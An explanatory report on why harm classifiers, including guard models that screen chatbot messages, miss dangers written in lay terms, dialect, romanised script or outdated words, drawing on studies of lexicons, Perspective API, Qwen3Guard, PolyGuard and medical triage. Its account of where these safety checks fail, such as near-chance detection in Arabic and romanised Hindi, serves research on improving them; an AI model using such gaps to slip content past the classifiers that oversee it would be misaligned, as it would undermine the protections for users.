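# How harm classifiers miss danger expressed in lay, dialect and outdated words

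## What is a harm classifier, and when does it miss danger because of the words used?

A harm classifier is a program that labels a message as dangerous or harmless, or gives it a risk score. The danger may be hate, abuse, suicidal intent or a medical emergency. Publishers use harm classifiers to check readers' comments, AI companies use them to check users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, and some health services use them to check patients' text messages. These organisations often receive more messages than their staff can read promptly, so if the classifier lets a message pass, staff may not read it for a long time, or at all.

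People can describe the same danger in different words. A doctor might write that a diabetic patient had a seizure, while the patient's sister writes that he has sugar and had a fit. A harm classifier recognises danger best when the wording resembles the text its developers built it from. One built from clinical notes is more likely to miss the sister's message than the doctor's, and one built from online comments in standard English can miss abuse in a dialect or another language. Some people exploit this gap deliberately, but this report is about people speaking as they normally do.

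### Four kinds of system

The simplest harm classifier is a keyword lexicon, a list of words used to flag any message that contains one of them. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested a lexicon made from HurtLex, a collection of offensive words in more than fifty languages, after removing very common words such as "people". When a lexicon misses something, anyone can check the list to see why.

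A toxicity classifier is a statistical model trained on examples that people have labelled. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017 and which at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes in a sentence or short text, with no information about who wrote it or to whom, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The user picks the threshold above which a message counts as flagged. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike real comment sections, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of harm. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, but researchers have used Perspective to label data, filter training text and grade language models, so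 some of its errors will probably outlast it.

A guard model is a language model trained to detect unsafe messages to or from an AI system. It takes written instructions as well as the message. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such model, Qwen3Guard, whose input includes a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the dialogue so far. It outputs "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", plus a category such as violence or self-harm. Whoever runs the model decides whether "controversial" counts as unsafe, which sets the threshold for flagging a message. Sabadin and colleagues gave the smallest version of Qwen3Guard harmless test sentences that resemble hate speech. In ten of eleven languages, it labelled 40–50% of them unsafe, or 78–85% when "controversial" was counted too.

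A triage classifier rates how urgently a health message needs attention. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, sort patients' questions into four levels: self-care, a routine visit, clinical review within a day or two, and emergency referral. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) uses six levels, from a life-threatening problem down to one that needs no further steps. Treating an emergency as routine is a much worse mistake than the reverse, because the patient can die, while the reverse mostly wastes a clinician's time.

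"Triage" refers to a task that almost any kind of system can do. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, compared keyword rules, small statistical models and large language models on the same patient messages. Each system received one message and recommended an action, judged whether the message described a hazard, or did both.

### Four kinds of wording

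Lay vocabulary is the words people without professional training use for a condition or danger. A writing guide from the NHS, the United Kingdom's public health service, shows how much these words can differ from clinical ones. The guide pairs "seizure" with "fit" and "abdomen" with "tummy", and recommends "high temperature" because user research found that people do not understand "fever" well. It also warns that some people take "chronic" to mean bad or serious, while doctors use it to mean long-lasting. A patient who writes of a chronic headache may be describing how much it hurts. This is hard for a classifier because the word is common in medical text and only the meaning is different.

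In many places, diabetes has a lay name that includes the word "sugar". *African Americans' Culturally Specific Approaches to the Management of Diabetes* (Spruill, Magwood and colleagues, 2015) describes the "sugar diabetes" of its participants, many of them Gullah people, descendants of enslaved Africans who live on the coast of South Carolina. According to *Tuberculosis- and Diabetes Mellitus-Associated Knowledge, Stigma, and Health-Seeking Behaviour in Ghana*, the words for the disease in Twi, Ewe and Ga all mean "sugar disease". Adding "sugar" to a keyword lexicon would not help much, since most messages that contain the word are about food. Consumer health vocabularies, such as the open-access one examined in *Consumers' Use of UMLS Concepts on Social Media* (Park, He and colleagues, 2016), link such lay terms to professional concepts.

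Such wording is common in real messages. Basu and colleagues compared 2,000 texts from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, with 41 scenarios scripted by physicians. Colloquialisms appeared in 59.1% of the real messages and 19.5% of the scripted ones. Abbreviations were less common in the real messages (24.5% against 36.6%) because the physicians had used medical shorthand. Forty-one scripts are too few to measure the differences precisely, but the results suggest that physicians don't accurately reproduce how patients write.

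A dialect has its own words, grammar and set phrases. Nurses on a genetics project among the Gullah kept hearing "I ain't claiming it" in conversations about diabetes. Spruill and colleagues asked 52 people what the phrase meant. For some, it expressed denial of the disease and a belief that God was in charge of the outcome. Others who used it acknowledged the disease and managed it, with God as a partner. A classifier that interpreted the phrase literally could record all of these people as saying they were not diabetic. Classifiers can also make the opposite error and over-flag dialect, which researchers have documented best for African American English.

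Many people mix languages within one message, which linguists call code-switching, or write a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script, which is called romanisation. The mildest form of mixing is borrowing a word. *Cardiovascular (Framingham) and type II diabetes (Finnish Diabetes) risk scores*, a set of interviews in rural Uganda, found that all but one participant used only "pulessa" for high blood pressure. The word is the English "pressure" adapted to Luganda, so a lexicon of English spellings would not match it. Romanisation changes every character. A Hindi speaker with a fever may type "bukhar" where a dictionary has बुखार. A program that compares characters cannot match the two spellings, although a bilingual reader would recognise them as the same word.

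Outdated vocabulary means words, or senses of words, that are now rarely used. An older person may still say "dropsy" for oedema, which is swelling from trapped fluid, or "apoplexy" for a stroke. "Consumption" once meant tuberculosis but now usually refers to eating or buying. Official and everyday language also change at different speeds. The NHS guide calls "smear test" a dated term for cervical screening, and the screening programme has dropped it, but the guide's writers still add the old name in brackets at first mention, presumably because patients use it.

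These kinds of words overlap. "Sugar" is a lay term everywhere and also part of the local dialect in some places. One text message can combine an old word with a second language.

### When the words are the cause

Rewording a message can show whether vocabulary caused a miss. For example, someone might text a clinic, "Nan's dropsy is worse and she can't get her breath lying down." Dropsy is an old word for oedema, or swelling, which together with breathlessness can be a sign of heart failure. If a triage classifier passes this message but flags it when "oedema" replaces "dropsy", the word caused the miss. The change in score can be small. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.52 to 0.47 is enough to prevent an alert.

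Some misses would happen whatever words were used, because the danger depends on information outside the text. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult might send it to a 13-year-old, but an older sibling planning a surprise present might also send it. Only the sender, the recipient and the rest of the conversation distinguish the two cases. The three researchers founded or advise a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in stressing context. Their example still holds, because a classifier that receives only the sentence has to give both messages the same score. Zhou and Li observe a similar problem in health messages when patients leave out how long a symptom has lasted or how severe it is.

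A classifier can also miss danger because its policy leaves the harm out. Qwen3Guard's category for suicide and self-harm covers content "advocating, directly encouraging, or detailing methods for" these acts. Someone who writes in plain standard English that they are thinking of ending their life does none of these things, so a model that applied the definition literally could pass the message. A broader line in the same policy, on queries that raise potentially harmful topics, might still cover it. Either way, the outcome depends far more on how the developers defined the category than on the person's choice of words.

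The right fix depends on why the classifier missed the danger. Adding "dropsy" to a lexicon or to the training data can correct a vocabulary miss, but it doesn't help if the classifier never receives the conversation or if its policy omits the harm. These causes are hard to separate in field data. The Medicaid messages that Basu and colleagues studied were more colloquial than the physicians' scripts, but they also came from a natural mix of cases, while the scripts described textbook emergencies. If a system catches fewer hazards in the real messages, wording is a plausible reason, but the different mix of cases could also contribute.

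### Counting the misses

Recall, which medical researchers usually call sensitivity, is the share of harmful messages that a classifier flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that it doesn't flag, or one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags.

The study by Basu and colleagues shows why all of these are necessary. Physicians judged 165 of the 2,000 patient messages to be hazards. A set of hand-written keyword rules caught 10 of the 165, for a recall of 6% and a miss rate of 94%. The rules also flagged 32 of the 1,835 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of just under 2%. Their accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, was about 91%. A program that never flagged anything would score 92%, because accuracy depends mostly on the harmless messages when harm is rare.

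A simple statistical model in the same study, which weighs the words in each message, caught 160 of the 165 hazards, but it also flagged 91% of the harmless messages. Raising the threshold until the model flagged no more than 10% of the harmless messages reduced the share of hazards it caught from 97% to 14%.

Because recall changes so much with the threshold, researchers also report AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on the threshold. AUC is the chance that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The model that caught 97% of the hazards had an AUC of 0.59, only a little better than guessing, and the keyword rules had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

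The same threshold can also be lenient in one language and harsh in another. Sabadin and colleagues found that one toxicity classifier gave harmless test sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A threshold of 0.5 would pass the typical French sentence and flag the typical Portuguese one, though nobody chose to treat the languages differently.

Overall figures can hide such differences. Suppose people send 100 harmful messages to a service. Ninety come from language community A, whose writing the classifier handles well, and ten come from community B, whose writing it does not handle well.

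| Community (invented figures) | Harmful messages | Flagged | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Both together | 100 | 86 | 14 | 86% |

The classifier misses half of B's harmful messages, and B accounts for more than a third of all misses but only a tenth of the harmful messages. The difference of 40 percentage points in recall between the communities is the service gap. A report that gave only the overall recall of 86% would make the classifier seem to work fairly well for everyone. The overall figure also gives developers little reason to close the gap, because raising A's recall from 90% to 95% would lift overall recall to 90.5%, while raising B's from 50% to 90% would lift it only to 90%.

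## Why does a classifier fail on unfamiliar words?

A service gap like the one between communities A and B can come from a classifier's word list, the way it splits words, its training data or its threshold. Each problem needs a different fix, and a classifier can have several at once.

### A lexicon matches only what is on its list

A program that uses a keyword lexicon looks for exact strings of characters, so if the list contains "seizure" but not "fit", it misses "fit". It also misses "siezure" unless it is programmed to allow for spelling mistakes. Its developers can add "fit", but then the program will also flag people who write about getting fit for the summer.

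A word list can also miss insults because of how it was made. HurtLex began as an Italian collection of offensive words and was translated semi-automatically into other languages, so it can easily lack insults that have no Italian counterpart. A difference in script can make the whole list useless. When Sabadin and colleagues ran their HurtLex lexicon on Hindi test sentences written in Latin letters, it matched nothing, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. It missed every hateful sentence but also flagged no harmless ones, so judging by the false-positive rate alone would have made Hindi look like the best-served language.

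A longer word list can catch more hate but also flag more harmless sentences. The researchers tested the English lexicon with and without very common words. Including them lowered the miss rate on implicit hate, meaning hateful statements that contain no slurs, swearing or open insults, from 60.7% to 45.7%. It also raised the share of harmless test sentences flagged from 52.7% to 70.2%. The lexicon caught implicit hate largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also appear in harmless sentences about the same groups.

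### Rare words reach a model in pieces

A learned model can react to words that nobody listed. Before the model reads the text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into units called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) examines the most common method, byte-pair encoding. This method begins with single bytes, which in English text are single characters. It then merges neighbouring units that often occur together in a large sample of text, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, usually tens of thousands of tokens or more. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several.

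A tokeniser may keep "doing" as one token but split "doin" into "do" and "in". "Jumper", the British word for a sweater, was a single token in a vocabulary of 64,000 but became "j" and "umper" in a vocabulary of 32,000. The splits also depend on the text used to build the tokeniser. One built from biomedical abstracts kept "precursor" whole and cut "queer" into three pieces, while one built from tweets did the reverse.

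Tokenisers often split unfamiliar words into pieces, which a classifier can have trouble connecting with the right label. For example, a tokeniser might cut "dropsy" into "drop" and "sy". In a triage classifier's training data, "drop" probably appears mostly in messages about eye drops or blood pressure, and "drop" followed by "sy" may never appear in a message labelled urgent. *A Study of Slang Representation Methods* (2022) reports that models split the slang words "snatched" and "bae" in this way, and suggests that this hurt classification because those words carried the key information. Word pieces can also cause false alarms. The toxicity model in *ToxCCIn* (2021) tended to treat certain pieces as toxic on their own, apparently because they are common in words such as "ignorant" and "arrogant".

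However, splitting words seems to do limited damage by itself. Wegmann and her co-authors trained small language models with different tokenisers and tested them on four tasks that depend on meaning, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. With the best tokeniser, the average score was 81.7 on the original text and 79.7 after a program added features of dialects such as Appalachian or Indian English ("How do I hire me an ethical hacker?"). Typing errors lowered the score much further, to 68.4. The dialect rules mostly changed grammar, so the small drop is weak evidence of how dialect words affect the models, and none of the four tasks involved detecting harm.

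Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, compared splitting with a more direct measure of how well a model handles a language. To measure splitting, they divided the number of tokens in a sentence by the number in its English equivalent. For one widely used multilingual model, the ratio was 1.26 for German and 2.19 for Kannada, a language of southern India. The other measure, information parity, uses the probability that a model assigns to a text:

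information parity = (−log probability of the English text) ÷ (−log probability of the same text in the other language)

A model that predicts a language poorly assigns its texts a low probability, which makes the bottom of the fraction large and the ratio small. In sorting texts by topic, information parity tracked the models' performance more closely than splitting did. Splitting mattered more when a model had to pick out the exact words that answered a question. Judging harm depends on meaning, so it is probably more like sorting by topic. If so, the number of pieces a word is split into matters less than how much the model has learned about the word from other text. The findings are correlations from a few fairly small models, so they can't settle the question.

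### Much multilingual safety data is translated English

A guard model learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, and most languages have few of them. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), this is partly because recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and expensive, and because language models often refuse to generate harmful examples. Developers therefore often translate English examples.

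One example is PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained it on 1.91 million exchanges between users and AI systems. About 1.47 million were machine translations of an English safety collection, and 0.43 million came from real conversations in many languages. The researchers copied the translations' labels from the English originals.

They also asked speakers of 16 languages to check a sample of 50 translations per language. The speakers rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, with Hindi highest at almost 85. Their majority verdict on whether a text was harmful was nearly always the same for the English and the translation, so the copied labels mostly fit. But the check covers only sentences that began in English, so it doesn't show whether a Hindi speaker would have written them, or which Hindi threats and insults have no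 English original. A translation program would normally translate "fever" as बुखार, not the "bukhar" that many people type.

Kumar and colleagues also measured the effect of training on real conversations. In one version of PolyGuard, adding them to the translations raised recall on a group of outside benchmarks from 79.8% to 81.3%, but lowered the score on PolyGuard's own translated benchmark by about one point. Training on the real conversations alone gave the highest recall on the outside benchmarks, 82.3%, but lowered the score on the translated one by 20 points. The real conversations differed from the translations in topic as well as wording, and there were fewer of them, so wording cannot account for the whole difference. Still, a high score on translated test sentences is weak evidence that a model will handle what people actually write.

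The Qwen Team also machine-translated its material for Qwen3Guard into 15 additional languages, citing the scarcity of multilingual safety data (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). The model supports 119 languages and dialects, but 94% of its training examples are in 13 languages, and almost half are in Chinese or English.

The team generated some of the original prompts from keyword lists. For explosives, it instructed a language model to use terms such as "bomb", "TNT" and "black powder". This adds variety, but only among words the team thought of. The team also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar structure, for example "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model would not associate "make" with danger. In that pair, "bomb" still separates the harmful prompt from the harmless one. A model would learn more about how people use "bomb" from a pair in which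 both prompts contained it.

Other developers reuse these collections. The multilingual version of the guard model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) was trained on more than a million examples from PolyGuard's collection, nearly twice the number of its own English examples. Any expressions missing from the PolyGuard data may therefore be missing from the newer model's training. Some developers use no human-written examples. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, describes a guard model trained entirely on text that language models generated. The developers added typing errors and paraphrases to this text, which probably helps with misspellings of common words but will seldom supply a regional or outdated word that the generating models rarely use.

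Translation can leave out local ways of writing. People in Taiwan, for example, use local slang, mix Mandarin with Taiwanese, and sometimes write with Zhuyin, a set of phonetic symbols. *TWGuard* (2026) notes that most existing safety datasets do not specifically include any of this. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that a harm can also change its meaning in translation. To reduce such errors, *CultureGuard* (2025) adapted English examples to each culture before translating them, then translated them back to check that the safety label still applied. Translating back can reveal a changed meaning, but a stilted sentence that no native speaker would write could still pass.

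### One threshold can treat languages differently

Even a classifier that ranks messages perfectly can miss more danger in one language than in another. Suppose five harmful messages score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55 in language A. In language B, the same messages each score 0.2 lower, at 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35. If the system flags every score of 0.5 or more, it misses none in A and two in B.

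Suppose also that three harmless messages score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in A, and again 0.2 less in B. Every harmful message scores above every harmless one in both languages, so the AUC is 1 in both. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would solve the problem in B, but it would also flag at least one harmless message in A.

| Threshold (invented scores) | Harmful missed in A | Harmless flagged in A | Harmful missed in B | Harmless flagged in B |
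|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.3 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |

Thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B would avoid every error. But the operator needs labelled messages in B to discover this, and an under-served language may have few.

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that Perspective API scored the same tweets differently in German and English, though this led to over-flagging. They machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. At the 0.7 threshold recommended in Perspective's documentation, a platform would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English.

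Two results suggest that the difference did not come from the translation program softening the German tweets. Italian tweets scored about the same as their English translations, and Italian tweets translated into German showed the same bias as the German originals. The researchers could not inspect the model to find the cause, but a few exact scores made up more than a tenth of the German results, which suggests a technical fault. The difference was larger for tweets with higher German scores, so subtracting a fixed amount from every German score would not have corrected it.

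### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues ran a test that shows several of these causes together. They used public hate-speech test suites in eleven languages, with sentences written or checked by native-speaking experts. For each language, they took about 140 examples of implicit hate and roughly 900 harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote a hateful statement to reject it. They tested five systems: the HurtLex lexicon, an open toxicity classifier, a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. Because the guard models were slower, they tested them on only a sample of the harmless sentences in most languages.

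The researchers used AUC to measure how well each system ranked implicit hate above the harmless sentences. They compared the systems with individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. Because the speakers had answered yes or no instead of giving a score, the researchers calculated each person's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences that the person labelled correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

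The lexicon's errors depended on how well its list covered each language. It flagged 53% of the harmless sentences in English and 4% in Arabic, and it missed 61% of the implicit hate in English and all of it in Arabic. Across the eleven languages, the rank correlation between the two error rates was −0.91, where −1 would mean that they ranked the languages in exactly opposite orders. The lexicon's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.43 and 0.53, so wider coverage replaced misses with false alarms without making the lexicon better at distinguishing implicit hate from harmless sentences.

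The toxicity classifier showed a similar but weaker pattern, with a correlation of −0.73. Here the cause was a difference in calibration between languages, as the classifier scored harmless sentences much lower in French than in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, and it flagged 42% of the harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese. Separate thresholds would not help much, because the classifier's AUC was only 0.52 to 0.64. A lower threshold for French would catch more hate but also flag many more harmless sentences.

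The guard models ranked the sentences better, though not in every language. The table gives the results for six of the eleven.

| Language | Small Qwen3Guard (AUC) | Large Qwen3Guard (AUC) | PolyGuard (AUC) | Native speakers (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
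| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one, which has about thirteen times as many parameters. AUC hardly changed in Arabic or romanised Hindi. Native speakers separated the sentences well in both languages, so unclear test sentences are probably not the reason. PolyGuard, which is nearly as big as the large Qwen3Guard, also stayed near chance in these two languages, although its training data included both.

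The large Qwen3Guard missed 63% of the implicit hate in Arabic and 77% in romanised Hindi, compared with 9–24% in the other nine languages. The small version missed 50% and 72%. The two versions had almost the same AUC, so the large one probably flagged fewer sentences of every sort, and it did flag fewer harmless ones. PolyGuard missed 16% in Arabic and 40% in romanised Hindi, but it flagged more than half of the harmless sentences in every language. Its false-positive rate was highest in Arabic, at 69%, so Arabic speakers would get more false alarms and more misses than speakers of most other languages.

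The test sentences came from templates, with only about 20 templates of implicit hate per language, so the results for a single language are less precise than 140 examples would suggest. The guard models were not intended to moderate hate speech. The suites are not translations of one another, so some may be harder than others. None of the eleven languages has very little training data, and the gaps could be larger in languages that do. The researchers also have a commercial interest in behaviour-based detection, although they released their code and the systems' outputs for others to check.

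### Form, function or too little data?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that both the misses and the false alarms occur because the systems judge a message's form (its words and other surface features) instead of its function (what it does, such as threatening someone or isolating them from their family). For example, two English test sentences contain the word "queer", but "We fought hard for queer rights" expresses solidarity, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an attack. The researchers expect a system that recognised function to work more evenly across languages, because people threaten and isolate others in every language. They have not tested this, and they note that the necessary test sets do not yet exist for grooming, coercion or scams.

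*GLiGuard* (2026) gives the argument some support. It reports that, in a sample of errors, its guard model reacted to words such as "charge" and "punish" when people had used them figuratively or innocently. Many apparent errors came from debatable labels, however, so not all of these cases count against the model.

Models do seem able to look beyond a word's form when their training data contains enough of its different uses. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an F1 score of 92.9 for a small model on XSTest, an English benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a Python process?" F1 combines recall with the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and 100 is perfect. Programmers often write about killing processes, so the model had probably learned from many harmless uses of the word. In the study that introduced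 the English test suite, four systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but labelled most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful. Sabadin and colleagues explain this by noting that swearing is common in harmless training text and reclaimed slurs are not.

Scarce data is therefore a serious rival explanation, though the results do not fit well with its simplest version, that a model does worse in languages with fewer safety examples. Arabic makes up 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's training data, more than German, French or Spanish (about 3% each). Dutch is part of a 5.6% share that also covers Polish, Hindi and all the other languages not listed separately. The large Qwen3Guard reached an AUC of 0.84 in Dutch and 0.59 in Arabic. However, these percentages leave out the ordinary text from which the underlying model first learned each language, and Dutch may benefit from its similarity to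 English and German.

The content of the training data may matter more than the amount. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores on PolyGuard's benchmark of requests translated from English. PolyGuard scored 85.4 in Arabic and 88.9 in English, and the large Qwen3Guard scored 81.9 and 86.7. Both models handle translated Arabic almost as well as English, but they did little better than guessing on the Arabic hate-speech suite. The two tests covered different types of harm, but that cannot fully explain the gap, because both models ranked implicit hate fairly well in English. The training data probably lacks Arabic examples of implicit hate in the words that native speakers use. It may also contain very little romanised Hindi.

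In languages with very little data, even a plainly worded danger may not activate what a model has learned about harm from English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined how language models represent harmful prompts internally. Literal translations and versions adapted to the local culture had similar representations, but both were only weakly connected to the patterns that the models associate with harm in English. The evidence for this is correlational.

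The argument that classifiers rely on form fits the lexicon and the toxicity classifier best, since neither could separate hate from similar-looking harmless messages even in English. The larger guard models did so fairly well in nine languages, so they must be picking up more than individual words. Their failure in Arabic and romanised Hindi does not show that they rely on form, because a model that understands a language poorly will also fail to recognise behaviour expressed in it. Sabadin and colleagues concede that recognising behaviour still requires understanding the language. They also note that classifiers over-flag African American English, even though English has more data than any other language. A general shortage of English text therefore cannot explain the over-flagging, but a shortage of accurately labelled dialect examples could, and balanced retraining could address that.

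Another experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could train one of the larger guard models on Arabic sentences written by native speakers, with the same words used in both hateful and harmless ways, and then test it on sentences from new templates. If its AUC rose close to the native speakers' 0.86, a lack of training examples would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 0.59, the model would need more than extra labelled sentences.

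## What does research on everyday medical vocabulary show?

Developers can help a system recognise unfamiliar wording by training it on more sentences or by listing which everyday phrases correspond to which medical concepts. *Development of a Consumer Health Vocabulary by Mining Health Forum Texts* traces work on such lists back to 1998, when a researcher linked the terms on a health website to professional vocabularies. Most researchers who built consumer health vocabularies wanted to improve web searches and help patients understand their medical records, not to detect emergencies, so only part of what they learned applies to harm classifiers.

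### Failed searches and misunderstood records

A search in everyday words can miss good medical pages that use different words. Plovnick and Zeng (2004), in *Reformulation of Consumer Health Queries with Professional Terminology*, tested whether replacing everyday words with professional terms would help. They interviewed patients and visitors at a Boston hospital and noted what each person wanted to know and what they typed into a search engine. The researchers then looked up the typed words in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a catalogue run by the US National Library of Medicine. It groups terms with the same meaning under one concept and gives each concept a preferred name, such as "cerebrovascular accident" for "stroke".

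Sixteen of the 46 queries contained a term with a different preferred name. Replacing those terms with the preferred names produced 18 new queries, which the researchers ran on both the whole web and MedlinePlus, the library's health website for the public. They compared how many of the first 30 results answered the person's question. The new wording did better in 15 of 36 comparisons (42%), worse in seven and the same in 14. Later papers often cite this as "about 40%" of reworded queries.

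Replacing search words with medical terms improved the results most when the original words were ambiguous. One person typed "flat head" to find out about plagiocephaly, an uneven skull shape in babies. Only two of the first 30 web results were about babies' heads, and others were about screwdrivers and a guitar. A search for "plagiocephaly" gave 25 relevant results. But replacing "petit mal seizure" with "epilepsy, absence" made the results worse, probably because few people write the name in that order.

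Sixteen queries are too few for a reliable percentage. The researchers also searched for each query as an exact phrase, which partly explains why 23 of the 68 searches found nothing. They knew from the interviews what each person meant, but a program would have to infer it from a query such as "flat head" alone.

Misunderstandings also happen when professionals use plain words. Zeng and Tse (2006), in *Exploring and Developing Consumer Health Vocabularies*, retell the case of a hospital patient with fluid in her lungs whose doctors told her she had "water in the lungs". She made herself vomit and urinated frequently in bed to get the water out. Her father and husband were plumbers. The doctors' phrase was easy to understand but suggested the wrong idea of how the body works.

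Zeng and Tse proposed using a consumer health vocabulary to translate searches, add plain names to medical records (such as "itching" beside "pruritus"), and interpret what patients type into health software (such as "hole in the heart"). The last use is closest to what a triage classifier does.

### How researchers build a vocabulary

The best-known example is the Open-Access and Collaborative Consumer Health Vocabulary. Its developers started from a year of searches on MedlinePlus, about 12 million in all. Zeng, Tse and colleagues (2007), in *Term Identification Methods for Consumer Health Vocabulary Development*, describe how they chose terms from these searches:

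1. A program set aside every search that already matched a UMLS term. It broke the others into short phrases and removed any phrase that matched, which left 18,454 candidates.
2. Six researchers voted on candidates that occurred more than 50 times, and discussed those on which they disagreed. A term had to be a complete phrase with a medical meaning of its own, so "bypass surgery" qualified and "fever in" did not. Misspellings such as "Chron's disease" (for Crohn's disease) were allowed, with the label "disparaged".
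3. Of the 1,893 phrases on which they reached a decision, the researchers accepted 753. The team then looked for the UMLS concept that matched each one.

The researchers also trained a statistical model on their own votes. It separated accepted from rejected phrases with an AUC of 0.955, so a program could do much of the first sorting. Using a program to find candidates and people to check them has since become common.

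This method works well for common expressions. Zeng and Tse found that "kidney stones" made up more than 95% of the searches for that condition, so one entry covers nearly everyone. But most expressions in the search logs occurred only once or twice, so a cut-off of 50 excludes them. A search engine can serve most people well without rare phrases, but a triage service has more reason to include them because a rare phrase may describe an emergency.

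The six voters were also researchers rather than patients, a choice Zeng and colleagues attribute to cost and logistics. For an earlier paper, *Exploring Medical Expressions Used by Consumers and the Media*, Tse and Soergel had lay participants pick out about 100,000 medical expressions in forum posts and printed articles.

Chen, Jagannatha and colleagues (2017), in *Ranking Medical Terms to Support Expansion of Lay Language Resources*, count 152,338 terms in the open-access vocabulary. *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts* gives 158,519, perhaps from a different version. Ibrahim, Gauch and colleagues (2021), in *An automated method to enrich consumer health vocabularies using GloVe word embeddings*, compared the lay terms with the names of the roughly 56,000 UMLS concepts they belong to and found that in 48% of cases the lay term was only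 a variant of the professional one, such as "headaches" for "headache".

The vocabulary was also last updated in 2011, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, and George Washington University's download page dates the main list of terms to February 4, 2011. The 2012 release notes in the National Library of Medicine's *VSAB* list little beyond deleted or corrected misspellings. A list from 2011 cannot contain newer terms such as "long Covid". The National Library of Medicine also leaves "disparaged" terms out of the copy it distributes with UMLS, so developers who use that copy lose many of the misspellings that the reviewers chose to keep.

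UMLS is still growing, and a recent release contains about 3.49 million concepts from 190 vocabularies (National Library of Medicine, 2025). Developers can therefore link lay terms to a current catalogue of medical concepts, but the largest free list of lay terms is about fifteen years out of date.

### Lay terms with no professional match

Zeng and Tse reviewed earlier studies in which programs had failed to match between 20% and 50% of lay expressions to professional vocabularies. That could mean that patients think in different concepts from doctors, or only that they use different words. Keselman, Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Consumer Health Concepts That Do Not Map to the UMLS*, distinguish four ways in which a lay term can relate to a professional one:

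| Relationship | Example |
|---|---|
| Same word, same concept | "pain" |
| Different word, same concept | "nosebleed" and "epistaxis" |
| Same word, different concept | "leg", which anatomists use only for the part between knee and ankle |
| No matching concept | "privates", which can mean the genitals, breasts or buttocks |

The researchers tried to match by hand 1,046 common lay terms that programs had failed to match, and succeeded with all but 64. Of these, 47 were ideas a doctor might also use, such as "bladder cancer treatment", which UMLS contained only as separate parts. The other 17 were purely lay. Some of them group things that doctors separate. For example, people used "vaginal bacteria" for both an infection and the organisms that normally live in the body. So most of the failures were differences in wording, which a longer list can fix.

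Purely lay terms made up nearly 4% of the terms from health forums (11 of 293), but under 1% of those from MedlinePlus searches (six of 753). The forums included many discussions of sexual health, which explains part of the difference. Keselman and colleagues also suggest that people imitate professional language when they use an official website and write more naturally to one another. If so, a vocabulary built from searches will miss some of the words people use when they aren't addressing an institution.

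The study did not count words that laypeople and doctors use with different meanings, and these may cause more trouble. For example, many people say "depression" when they mean sadness, but a program would match the word to the illness and flag no error.

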